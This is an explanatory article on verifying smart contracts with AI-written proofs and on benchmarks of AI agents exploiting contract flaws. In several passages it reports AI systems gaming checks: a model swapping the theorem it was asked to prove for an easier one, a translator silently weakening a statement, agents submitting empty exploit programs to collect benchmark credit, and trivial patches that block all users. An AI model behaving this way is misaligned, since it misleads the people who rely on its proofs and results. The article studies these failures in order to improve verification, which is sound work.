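Most of the technical limits matter less for contracts. All the computers on Ethereum have to get the same result from the same transaction, so contracts don't have competing threads or unpredictable timing. Contracts run on the EVM, and researchers have written a full description of it and tested that description against official cases, so the machine in the proof matches the one people use. Contracts are also short. The deposit contract's bytecode is about a sixth as long as the 18,000-instruction program.

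The fuzz-test theorems cover a program that receives one input and exits. Contracts are harder in one respect, because a contract keeps its balances between calls and has to withstand any series of calls from hostile users. As the previous section explained, a proof about every series often depends on finding a stronger invariant. People can leave that search to an untrusted model. The invariant is a step in the proof, so a wrong one makes the proof fail and can't let a false result through.

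The property itself doesn't transfer well to smart contracts. A contract that hits an error usually reverts, which protects its users, and none of the eight older exploits described earlier depended on a crash. They used flaws closer to what Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

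"Does not crash" means much the same for any program, so the researchers could take it from existing tests. "Cannot be drained" is much harder to state. A rule that the contract's balance never falls would forbid withdrawals. A rule that nobody takes out more than they put in would forbid interest and stop liquidators from buying collateral at a discount. "Nobody takes out more than they are entitled to" sounds right, but somebody has to define the entitlement. In a lending contract it depends on prices, and under Mango's own formula Eisenberg was entitled to borrow about $110 million.

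Specifications are easier to get when existing code or a published standard already defines the right behaviour. For translating code from one language to another, Theorem's *lf-lean* generates the specification automatically from the original code, since the translation has to do the same thing. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of a compression algorithm follows its published standard. Similar cases for smart contracts include a rewrite that should only reduce fees, a token that has to follow a standard, and Moonwell's upgrade, which wasn't supposed to change any market's price. AI-written proofs are most likely to be useful soon in jobs like these.

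A new design has no existing specification for a model to copy, and researchers can grade a model's specifications only where they already have correct ones. *CLEVER*, a benchmark from 2025, has 161 small programming problems, each with a hidden specification. The model has to write a specification that matches the hidden one, then write code and prove that the code complies. Models at the time struggled, though current ones would presumably do much better. Even a perfect score would cover only problems for which somebody already knew the correct specification.

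In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with that work, but the Signal project supports their claim, since its people had to guide and approve the specifications while agents wrote the proofs on their own. Tolmach and Klaus also say that models find real bugs while turning code into formal statements, because they have to spell out what the code assumes. A team can benefit from those bug reports before agreeing on a full specification.

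## How can a contract with a checked proof still be unsafe?

A proof checker confirms that a property follows from a description of the contract and a set of assumptions. People can still lose money if the property wasn't the one they needed, or if the real contract, network or market differs from the description. Both mistakes are easier to miss now that AI systems can write proofs faster than people can read the properties and descriptions behind them.

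### A property that is true but too weak

Suppose a developer writes a token contract and proves this about its transfer function:

total of all balances after = total of all balances before

This rule would catch a function that created tokens from nothing. But a function that lets anyone move anyone else's tokens satisfies it, because theft doesn't change the total. In 2020, MakerDAO's verified auction code sold collateral for almost nothing without violating its specification, which had a similar gap.

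### Empty proofs

A proof can also succeed because nothing meets its assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from *FaithformBench*, by Cornish and colleagues (2026), in which an AI tool called Kimina had to translate a deliberately false step into Lean:

if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. But Kimina's translation restricted x to whole numbers, and no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, any claim about things that don't exist counts as true, so the false step could be proved, as could a claim that 3^(x+2) = 7.

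A contract can also pass verification because two assumptions in its specification conflict. Suppose one engineer, to help the solver, assumes that every price is below $1,000, and another assumes in a different file that ether costs at least $1,500. No state satisfies both, so every rule about ether loans passes, including "nobody can withdraw another user's money" and its opposite. A quick test is to have the tool try to prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1, under the same assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

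Cornish and colleagues found silent corrections like Kimina's in every specially trained translation tool they tested, most often in the tools that were best at translating correct statements. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. So if a statement compiles in Lean, that is weak evidence that it means what its author intended.

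### A model that leaves out part of the machine

When an AI system reads code and writes a formal model of it, the model may describe a different program. The team that built SysMoBench, a benchmark for this task, asked Claude to model part of Etcd, a database that keeps several computers in agreement. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude returned essentially the model from the paper that introduced the method Etcd uses to keep them in agreement. It passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd's code. Models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the real code.

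Experts also leave things out of specifications. In *Vitalik*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2026) recalls a bug researchers found in 2011 in CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. The compiler could produce an instruction with a number too big for its 16-bit field. CompCert's description of the processor set no limit on that number because its developers assumed the next program in the chain would reject anything too large.

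Researchers can test a shared description of the EVM and reuse it across contracts. Nethermind, an Ethereum engineering company, wrote one in Lean that passed 22,330 of 22,332 official tests. This is far better than writing a new description for each contract, but a proof could still be wrong about behaviour that the two failed tests cover or that no test covers.

A description of the EVM also covers only what happens on the blockchain. In the KelpDAO theft of April 2026, according to Runtime Verification, every audited component on the blockchain performed exactly as specified, but the attackers had compromised the systems around those components. Even a proof that covered the contracts completely could have left out the computers that sent them messages.

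### A compiler that changes the program

A bug in some versions of the Vyper compiler allowed thefts from several pools on the trading service Curve in July 2023. Some of the money was later returned.

The pools had separate functions for deposits and withdrawals, and the developers had put the same lock on both to prevent reentrancy. While one locked function is running, no other function with that lock should be able to start. This requires both functions to check the same value in the contract's storage, which records whether the lock is closed. The faulty compiler versions gave each function a separate value. When a withdrawal sent out ether, the recipient's code could call the deposit function, which ran with half-updated records because its own lock was still open.

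A test that tried to enter the withdrawal function twice would have passed, because the function's own lock blocked the second entry. A proof about the source code would also have passed if it assumed the lock worked as intended. Later versions of the compiler corrected the fault in 2021, but contracts already on the blockchain still had it.

*Deep Verification*, part of Vyper's documentation, uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between what was proved and what runs on the blockchain. It notes that most verification covers only one layer and assumes the others are correct. One remedy is to prove properties of the compiled code, as Anthropic did for ordinary software. Keles favours this because a machine's rules are presumably simpler than a programming language's, and one description of the machine works for every language. But he thinks it solves only a small part of the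 problem, since people still have to trust the description of the machine.

Some programmers now leave out the compiler, and zkSecurity has described writing programs only in RISC-V assembly (a processor's basic instructions) and Lean. The idea dates from 2013, but the proofs took too much labour until machines began writing them in 2025. *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs* (Hirai, 2026) recommends programming languages whose formal definitions fit in a few pages, so that anyone interested can compare them with what they know.

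### Contracts that fail together

Suppose a vault holds 50 ether and dollar tokens worth another 50 ether, and has issued 100 shares, so each share is worth 1 ether. Its developers have proved that no transaction lowers the value of a share. A separate lending contract accepts the shares as collateral, and its developers have proved that it never lends more than two-thirds of the value the vault reports for them.

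Someone now withdraws 50 shares. The vault cancels the shares, sends 25 ether, and then sends the dollar tokens. After the ether leaves but before the tokens do, the vault holds assets worth 75 ether for the 50 remaining shares, so it reports 1.5 ether per share. If the recipient's code can call the lending contract at that moment, the lending contract will accept shares at 1.5 times their value.

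Both proofs are valid. The vault's property holds before and after every transaction, but the lender can read the value during one. A lock on the vault may not help, because developers often lock only the functions that change something and not the ones that report a value. To catch the fault, a checker has to write down the lender's assumption that the reported value is right whenever anybody can read it, and then check the vault against that assumption.

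Buterin thinks automated proof is especially valuable here, because the most troublesome bugs often occur where two parts of a system interact, and people can't reason about the whole system at once. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls for guarantees that cover the entire stack, not isolated proofs. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, is more doubtful, because modern programs are parts of systems spread across organisations that don't share their code. That objection is weaker on Ethereum, where anybody can read a contract's bytecode. But nobody can verify a vault together with a lending contract that hasn't been written yet, so the vault's developers have to state what outsiders may rely on and prove that.

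### Settings changed after the proof

A lending contract might come with a proof that no loan exceeds L times the value of its collateral, where L is a limit that governance sets. The proof covers every value of L, so it still holds if a vote raises L from 0.67 to 1.2. But borrowers can then take loans worth more than their collateral and profit by not repaying them.

The developers can prevent this by having the code reject any L above, say, 0.8 and proving that no call can get around the limit. If governance can replace the code, the proof only applies until the next upgrade. A project that relies on proofs therefore needs to rerun them before each vote, on the exact state that the proposal would create.

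### MakerDAO's equation

A setting that governance controls was also behind a surprise at MakerDAO in 2022. MakerDAO creates Dai as debt, so there should be exactly as much debt as Dai. Its developers called this the Fundamental Equation of Dai:

total Dai = bad debt + sum over collateral types of (debt units × rate)

Charging interest on every loan separately would take too much computation, so the contract records each loan in fixed units and raises one rate for all loans with the same type of collateral. If the rate starts at 1 and grows 5% a year, it reaches 1.05² = 1.1025 after two years, and a borrower with 100 units owes 110.25 Dai.

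Kurt Barry of MakerDAO and Uri Kirstein of Certora write in *When Invariants Aren't* that people had known the equation since 2018 and even thought it mathematically provable. MakerDAO also had real proofs. DappHub's *k-dss* specifies when each function of each contract succeeds or reverts and what it does, and checks this against a formal description of the EVM. But those proofs covered functions one at a time, and the equation is a claim about all of them together.

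MakerDAO's engineers checked the equation with Certora's prover while preparing modified contracts for other blockchains. The prover reported that the function for setting up a new collateral type could break the equation. That function sets the rate to 1, and the prover had found a state in which the rate was zero but borrowers already had debt units. A prover can consider states that a contract never reaches, so the engineers had to check whether the contract could reach this one. They soon saw that it could, because another function can lower the rate to zero.

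Suppose there is one collateral type and no bad debt:

| Step | Total Dai | Debt units | Rate | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 110.25 | 100 | 1.1025 | 110.25 |
| Governance lowers the rate to zero, which cancels the matching Dai | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance sets up the same type again | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Borrowers would now owe 100 Dai that don't exist. A shortage like this could push the price of Dai above one dollar and make loans hard to repay.

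Barry and Kirstein say no funds were at risk, then or earlier. Both their employers had an interest in saying so, but their reasoning is convincing. Only governance and contracts it trusts can call the two functions, governance could already do much worse damage by other means, and a timelock delays its actions. Dai had a market value of about $6.5 billion at the time, and the contracts had been through audits, fuzzing and years of use. A public test setup now reproduces the violation with an ordinary fuzzer.

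### What is a proof worth when proofs are cheap?

In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes the new interest in verification mainly to AI coding. Agents write programs that people don't fully understand, but they also make those programs easier to verify. The debate in 2026 is largely about how far easier verification makes up for the lack of understanding.

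Buterin expects AI systems that find bugs to cause serious trouble for a while, but thinks defenders will end up better off than before, partly because of AI-written proofs. Users would only have to read the statements proved about a codebase, not all of its code. He wants a small, heavily verified core, surrounded by less reliable software with few permissions.

Buterin also says that verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. His main example is a STARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a computation ran correctly. The software is very complicated, but its central property can be stated in one sentence, which is that if the proof passes, either the program gives that output or somebody has broken the underlying cryptography. A lending contract is closer to the opposite, because its code may be only a few hundred lines long, while whether lenders get their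 money back depends on prices, keepers and votes. His argument is therefore much stronger for Ethereum's underlying infrastructure than for many of the contracts that run on it.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification. They don't dispute that AI-written proofs are useful, but they object to treating a successful proof check as showing that the code is correct, particularly if one AI system wrote the proof along with a model and specification that nobody reviewed. They point to seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines that has been proved to do exactly what its specification requires. Experts spent years on that specification before any proof mattered.

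Buterin accepts much of this. He writes that no proof can compare a program with what people intend, because nobody can put a human intention into a computer. He has also seen a model replace the statement it was supposed to prove to make its work easier. He proposes stating the intention in several different ways, as code, examples, types and theorems, and having a computer check that they agree. He concedes that ten provably equivalent versions of the EVM might all contain the same fatal flaw, but he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's versions.

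In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) doubts that better tools can close the specification gap. Whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the world outside the program, so he doesn't consider this a directly technical question.

Keles is optimistic about the methods but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". He argues that the phrase used to be informative because proofs took so much work and researchers had reputations to protect, so readers could assume that nobody had spent years proving something trivial. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software by 10 and of "formally verified" software by perhaps 1,000. He wants people to name the properties they proved and list the assumptions behind the proof. A statement about a pool might read: "We proved that no series of calls lowers the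 value of a share. We assumed that the token contracts follow their standard. We didn't check the price oracle or the voting rules."

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised an older version of this worry in the late 1970s. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof by reading it, teaching it and using it in other work, and that nobody would do this for long, dull proofs about programs. With proof checkers, people no longer need to read such proofs to trust them. But people still need to read the statements being proved, and AI systems now produce more of these than people have time to read.

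Mathematicians have run into the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean mathematics blog, says that AI-generated Lean code is an important signal but needs certain tests first, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on the papers.

Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* argues that enthusiasts overestimate, and sceptics underestimate, how often verification is worth its cost. The company builds machine-checked proofs and says its view is "not disinterested". Cheaper proofs should make more contracts worth verifying, but they help less when a contract's specification still needs weeks of expert discussion.

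### How to test a specification

A team can check its specification before it checks the code. For contracts in Pectra, an upgrade to Ethereum, a16z crypto's *Formal verification of Pectra system contracts with Halmos* separates reasoning about the specification document from proving that the code matches it.

Another method is to put faults into the code deliberately and see whether the specification catches them. For the token's transfer function, the results might look like this:

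| Fault inserted | Rule: transfers don't change the total | Rule: nobody's balance falls without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| The sender keeps the tokens and the recipient gets them too | Caught | Missed |
| Anyone can move anyone's tokens | Missed | Caught |
| The function moves one unit too few | Missed | Missed |

The last fault shows that the specification needs another rule, such as that the recipient gets exactly the amount sent. Some inserted changes are harmless, so a person has to look at each one that still passes the proof check. In *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, Regehr and Livinskii used a related method on a tool that checks compilers. They generated random functions, altered each one slightly, and ran both versions to discard the pairs that behaved alike. They then checked whether the tool reported the difference in the remaining pairs. Unlike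 the token example, which tests the rules, this method tests the prover, which can also have bugs.

A team can test its rules against real faults from past exploits. A solvency rule for a new lender should fail on Euler's code with the donation function and pass on the repaired version. If it passes on both, it is too weak. It's better to keep some exploits back until the rules are finished, because an author who has just read about Euler may write a rule that catches that exploit and little else. The team should also run the rules on ordinary transactions, since a rule that forbids normal withdrawals is wrong too.

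Independently written specifications can catch misunderstandings that inserted faults won't. Two people each write a specification from the same description of the contract's purpose, without seeing the code. A solver can then search for a case that one specification allows and the other forbids. If one person values collateral at the latest reported price and the other at what it would sell for, the solver will find a loan on which the specifications disagree, and the team can decide which valuation to use before anyone deposits money. Buterin suggests something similar, asking ten friends to list the properties a program should have. Ten copies of one model would be a poor substitute, because they are likely to misread the description in the same way.

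Finally, someone should translate the formal rules back into plain language for the people who would bear the loss. A model can draft the translation, but a person should check it against the rules. In a study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. The translation should include the cases where a rule gives no protection, with amounts. For MakerDAO's borrowers in 2020, "If nobody else bids, your collateral can sell for nothing" would have been enough warning.

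## How well do AI systems find and exploit flaws in contracts?

Another way to check a contract is to let an AI agent attack a copy of it. The agent works on a simulated blockchain, often started from the real network's state at a chosen moment, so it can trade, borrow and call contracts without touching anyone's money. If the agent makes a profit, anyone can replay its transactions and confirm the result. Nobody has to write a full specification first, though a person may still have to decide whether the profit was legitimate.

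If an AI agent fails to exploit a contract, the contract may be sound or the agent may be a poor attacker. Researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how well agents find and exploit flaws.

### Half of 405 past exploits

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or tricking people. An AI agent gets the contract's source code, its balances and details of the markets where its tokens trade. The agent starts with a million units of the network's currency and has 60 minutes to write a program that increases its balance by at least 0.1 units.

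Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Each model had eight attempts at each contract. A contract counted as exploited if any of up to 80 attempts worked, so the total overstates what one model would do in one run.

The models might have read about many of these attacks during training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 (56%) of the 34 contracts attacked after March 2025, which is later than most of the models' training data. Opus 4.5 had more recent training data, so the researchers tested it only on the 20 contracts attacked after 1 June 2025, and it exploited 13. The models succeeded about as often on the newer contracts as on the full set, which suggests that they weren't just repeating attacks they had read about.

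Xiao and colleagues conclude that agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits on their own. But every agent in this test was given a contract that someone had already exploited, while a real attacker would first have to find a vulnerable one.

### What the revenue figures measure

SCONE-bench also reports revenue, which is the currency an agent gains, converted to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Revenue can differ between agents that exploit the same contract, which success rates don't show. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 found more places where the same flaw applied.

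The revenue from an exploit depends mainly on how much money the contract holds. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between revenue and the complexity of the code. The models took $4.6 million from the 19 newer contracts, and 92% of it came from two of them. The other 17 yielded about $370,000, an average of roughly $22,000 each.

Profits from real thefts are just as uneven. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 past attacks and established the attacker's profit in 539 of them. The median profit was $49,000, and the largest was $513 million, nearly half of the $1.1 billion total.

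A few rich contracts can make progress look much faster when it is measured by revenue. Xiao and colleagues found that the share of newer contracts that models could exploit rose 28-fold in a year, from 2% to 56%, while revenue rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Revenue may be the better guide to what thieves stand to gain, but the share of contracts exploited is more useful to someone checking a particular contract.

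### A scan of contracts with no known flaws

Revenue also leaves out the cost of searching. To estimate that cost, the researchers ran agents on contracts with no reported vulnerabilities. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on the Binance Smart Chain network over six months, then kept the 2,849 tokens that had public source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 in liquidity.

GPT-5 made one attempt at each contract, at an average cost of $1.22 and a total cost of $3,476. It found two previously unknown flaws worth a total of $3,694, for a profit of only $218. Sonnet 4.5 also found two. An attacker could cut the cost by skipping unpromising contracts. Models are also getting more efficient. Over four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process for each successful exploit fell by about two-thirds.

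The researchers couldn't get either flaw fixed. The developers of one contract didn't reply, and the researchers found no way to contact the developers of the other. A volunteer rescued the money at risk in the first contract. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the second contract, a thief discovered it independently and took about $1,000. Developers who scan a contract with such an agent before release can still change the code.

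The scan doesn't show that the other 2,847 contracts are safe. Each agent tried each of them once, and in the benchmark, agents missed many flaws even with eight attempts.

### Twelve contracts out of twelve

In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (May 2026) tested models on an updated SCONE-bench. It contained only 12 exploits, all reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model tested. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release partly because of its skill at writing exploits, succeeded on all 12. Its simulated revenue was $35 million, about 75% more than the next-highest model's.

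Much of that gap came from two contracts, Truebit and Makina. Only one other model, Claude Opus 4.7, could exploit Truebit, and no other model could exploit Makina. The totals of $4.6 million in December and $35 million in May came from different contracts, so the rise doesn't measure progress either. Cheng and colleagues did run earlier Claude models on the same 12 contracts, and estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. With so few contracts, one large success can change that estimate a lot.

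The perfect score also came from eight attempts per contract. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 94% of the time, and the model would have about an even chance of exploiting all 12 contracts. So a model could get a perfect score and still miss most flaws in a single run. Mythos Preview may be much more reliable than that, but the score alone doesn't show it. Someone who uses an agent to check a contract should let it try many times.

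### Detecting, patching and exploiting

SCONE-bench gives credit only for taking money. EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm, also tests whether agents can report and repair flaws. It uses 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. Most come from open competitions that pay independent reviewers for the flaws they find, and some come from the security review of Tempo, a blockchain built for payments.

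| Mode | What the agent does | How the grader scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Audits a codebase and writes a report | Recall of the flaws that human auditors found, and the rewards those flaws earned |
| Patch | Changes the vulnerable code | Normal functions must still work and the exploit must fail |
| Exploit | Drains funds from contracts on a private test network | Software replays the agent's transactions and checks the result |

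GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% in exploit mode, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* gives slightly different launch figures of 72.2% and 31.9%. The exploit tests covered only 24 flaws at launch, so removing one could account for both changes.

Agents did worse in the other two modes. When auditing, they sometimes stopped after finding one problem. OpenAI suggests that agents are better at exploiting contracts because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone. An auditor can't tell when it has found every flaw, because nothing in the code shows how many remain.

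Detect mode also has no reliable way to score findings that the human auditors didn't report, which may be real flaws or false alarms. The benchmark therefore measures only recall, so false alarms don't lower an agent's score.

The exploit tests are simpler than real attacks in some ways. They run on a clean, single-chain test network, sometimes with stand-ins for the contracts the target would normally interact with. They also exclude attacks that depend on precise timing. OpenAI notes that many heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than the ones in the competitions and may be harder to exploit.

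### Four flaws that may not exist

OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of EVMbench soon after its release and concluded that four of the flaws labelled as serious can't be exploited. One supposedly let a customer of an exchange cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract rejects any cancellation of an order with no owner. Another depended on a subtraction going below zero, which causes the transaction to revert in the version of Solidity the contract uses.

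In detect mode, a wrong label lowers the score of an agent that correctly ignores the supposed flaw and raises the score of one that makes the same mistake as the auditor. Four errors among 117 flaws would change a score by at most 3.4 percentage points, though that could still reorder agents with similar scores. OpenZeppelin checked only some of the flaws, so there may be more errors. But all four came from the Tempo material, so they are weak evidence about the flaws from competitions.

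OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI security tools, so it has an interest in how people judge this benchmark. Its objections are specific enough for other programmers to check against the code. The objections matter less for successful exploits, because an agent that drains money must have exploited a real flaw.

### Had the models seen the answers?

EVMBench's agents have no internet access, so they can't look up the audit reports during the test, but they may have read them in training, a problem called contamination. OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) report in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that about 36 of the 40 codebases come from competitions that ended before August 2025, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of memorised answers.

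*CyberChainBench* offers some indirect evidence of contamination, where a model has seen the attacks in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified the flaw in 36.3% of attacks from before 2025 but only 20.9% of later ones. Its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Contamination would produce this pattern, because a model that has read about an attack can more easily name the flaw but still has to write working code. Another possible explanation is that newer flaws are harder to recognise.

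Huang and colleagues treat every attack from 2025 onwards as newer than the models' training data. But Cheng and colleagues put the latest training cutoff among Anthropic's models at January 2026, so Opus 4.7's training data may include accounts of some of these attacks. If it does, the drop on unfamiliar flaws could be larger than measured.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a clearer case from outside smart contracts. Its ExploitBench test uses known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it exploited a different published flaw that it recalled. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI believes contamination may have inflated the result.

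Remembering old attacks is still useful for checking contracts. An agent that remembered the theft from Hundred Finance could have warned Sonne Finance about the same flaw. But a score that depends on memory doesn't reliably predict how well the agent will do on a new design with a new flaw.

### No exploit in 110 attempts

Peng, Wu and Zhou, of Zhejiang University and the security company BlockSec, collected 22 real attacks that happened after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested was already public. They did this to avoid testing models on attacks in their training data. In March they ran eight agents on these attacks in detect mode. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reported the right flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded (65%).

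Five agents then each had up to six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents mostly spent their time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. In other attempts, they gave up after several failed transactions or couldn't combine the steps that a profitable attack needed.

Peng and colleagues say this contradicts the original EVMbench paper's conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle and exploiting them is comparatively easy. The paper based that conclusion on tests in which agents were given hints. GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when it was told how the flaw worked, and to 95.8% when it also got hints about the grading. Those tests ran on simplified networks, whereas the contracts in the March test had their real balances and connections to other contracts.

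The team also reran EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, settings and scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The best detection score was 47.5%, close to the 45.6% reported at launch. But the models ranked in a different order, and switching scaffolds changed some scores by up to five percentage points. In exploit mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, well below the figure OpenAI reported.

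Most combinations ran only once, so chance may explain some of these differences. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 16.7% at the next one up, a difference of five flaws out of 24. A gap of that size between single runs is weak evidence for choosing one agent over another.

### Why did Mythos Preview succeed in May?

Within about two months, researchers reported that agents exploited none of 22 recent contracts and that an agent exploited all of 12. The tests differed in several ways:

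| | Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 22, attacked after mid-February 2026 | 12, with exploits reported after 1 January 2026 |
| Best-known models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Attempts per contract | Mostly one | Eight |
| Best result | None exploited | All 12 exploited |

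Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, but that can't be the whole explanation. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts on SCONE-bench in December, but its successor, Opus 4.6, was one of the agents that failed on all 22 in March.

The number of attempts could explain a good part of this. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success, eight independent attempts will include at least one success 64% of the time, which is close to Opus 4.5's result. An agent with the same 12% chance would fail 22 single attempts in a row about 6% of the time, but it's much less likely that five agents would all do so. Repeated attempts at one contract also aren't fully independent, so eight attempts probably help less than this calculation assumes.

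The rest may come from what the agents were given. In the December version of SCONE-bench, each agent started with the contract's balances, market details, a large sum of money and a tool for finding good trades. In the March test, the agents had to look up the contract's state and obtain the tokens they needed. *CyberChainBench* also suggests that help matters. It gave agents the faulty function and the type of flaw, and let them test their exploits repeatedly for 30 minutes. With that help, Opus 4.6 recovered an average of 37.4% of the real attackers' profits, though mostly on older attacks.

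The two sets of contracts may also have differed in difficulty. Running Mythos Preview on the 22 contracts under the March conditions would distinguish between these explanations. For now, the results are good evidence that agents of early 2026 often failed without help in the March test, and that a stronger agent with several attempts could exploit recent contracts in the May test. Neither result gives a general success rate for AI attackers.

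### Finding a flaw doesn't mean fixing it

*CyberChainBench*, published in June 2026, is the broadest of these tests. For detection, the agent gets little more than a contract's address and a point in time. It has to fetch the code, which is available only as bytecode for about a fifth of the contracts, and name both the faulty function and the type of flaw. To test repairs, the researchers replay the original attack and ordinary users' transactions on the patched contract, which has to stop the attack and let the ordinary transactions through.

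The agent using GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. The detection and exploitation scores aren't directly comparable, because agents got the location and type of the flaw before trying to exploit it. The patching score is low even though agents got the same help plus a record of the attack.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also kept ordinary transactions working. Huang and colleagues attribute this to trivial patches that stop everyone from using the function. A team that lets an agent repair its own code therefore has to check both that the attack fails and that users can still deposit, trade and withdraw.

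The agents also exploited weaknesses in the grading. An early version gave partial credit for any exploit program that compiled, and agents submitted empty programs to get it. The researchers then changed the rules to reward agents only for the money they took. Developers who use an agent to check contracts have the same problem if they accept its account of what it tried, so they should replay its transactions and keep its logs.

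Price affected scores less than one might expect. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37 per exploit task, while GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per task. A project therefore can't assume that only well-funded attackers will use capable agents.

### The models that came afterwards

These contract results come from models available by mid-2026, and newer models are considerably better at exploiting other software. In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on browsers, operating systems and other programs, but its list of cybersecurity tests includes no smart-contract benchmark. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Astra also solved 10 of 22 separate challenges, almost all based on previously unknown flaws,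 while its predecessor solved one.

Anthropic reports similar progress. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the earlier Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic calls them the strongest cybersecurity models it had released at that point.

Reading code closely and testing attacks over many steps are useful in both fields, so these models would probably beat the mid-2026 scores on contracts. It's harder to say by how much, because attacking contracts can require skills that breaking a browser doesn't, such as working out whether a market is deep enough to support a loan. The older scores are best read as a minimum for what attackers can now do.

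### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, whether a person or an AI system carried it out. If an attack fails, the strength of the evidence that the contract is safe depends on how often that attacker succeeds when there is a flaw.

Suppose 20 out of every 100 new contracts have an exploitable flaw, and an agent can exploit 65% of those, as Opus 4.5 did on recent SCONE-bench contracts. The agent breaks 13 contracts, and 7 of the remaining 87 still have a flaw. The risk that a contract has a flaw therefore falls from 20% to 8% if the agent fails to break it. If the agent breaks none of the 100, like the agents in March, the risk stays at 20% no matter how long it tried.

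Some flaws are harder to find than others, which this calculation ignores. In the March detection test, all or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22 flaws, and none found another four. An agent that catches every simple mistake may have almost no chance of catching the flaw that a particular contract is likely to have. In that case, a hundred runs that find nothing would look more convincing than one, but would add little evidence that the contract is safe.

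The attacker's resources also limit what a test can show. An agent that starts with too little money may miss an attack that a flash loan would pay for, and one that works on an isolated copy of a contract can't exploit its connections to other contracts. Nearly all the attacks in *CyberChainBench* happen within a single transaction, so success there is weak evidence that an agent would notice that a voting rule lets someone spend several weeks buying control, or that keepers would stop bidding in a crash.

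A team can measure how well an agent exploits flaws in the team's code by inserting known flaws into copies of the contract, much as it would to test a specification. The copies should include the kinds of flaw that would cost users most, and the agent shouldn't know which copies are faulty. If the agent exploits only three out of ten, its failure to break the real contract is little evidence that the contract is safe. Even a score of ten out of ten may overstate the agent's skill, because inserted flaws can be easier to find than natural ones.

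A test result also gets weaker with time, because the contract may stay on the blockchain unchanged for years while attackers switch to better models. A test with the best agent of 2026 covers only attackers of about that skill. Teams can rerun the attack whenever a stronger model comes out, but a new finding helps only if the contract has a way to pause, limit withdrawals or change its code before somebody else finds the same flaw.

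## Can an audit by people, by AI or by both clear a contract for use?

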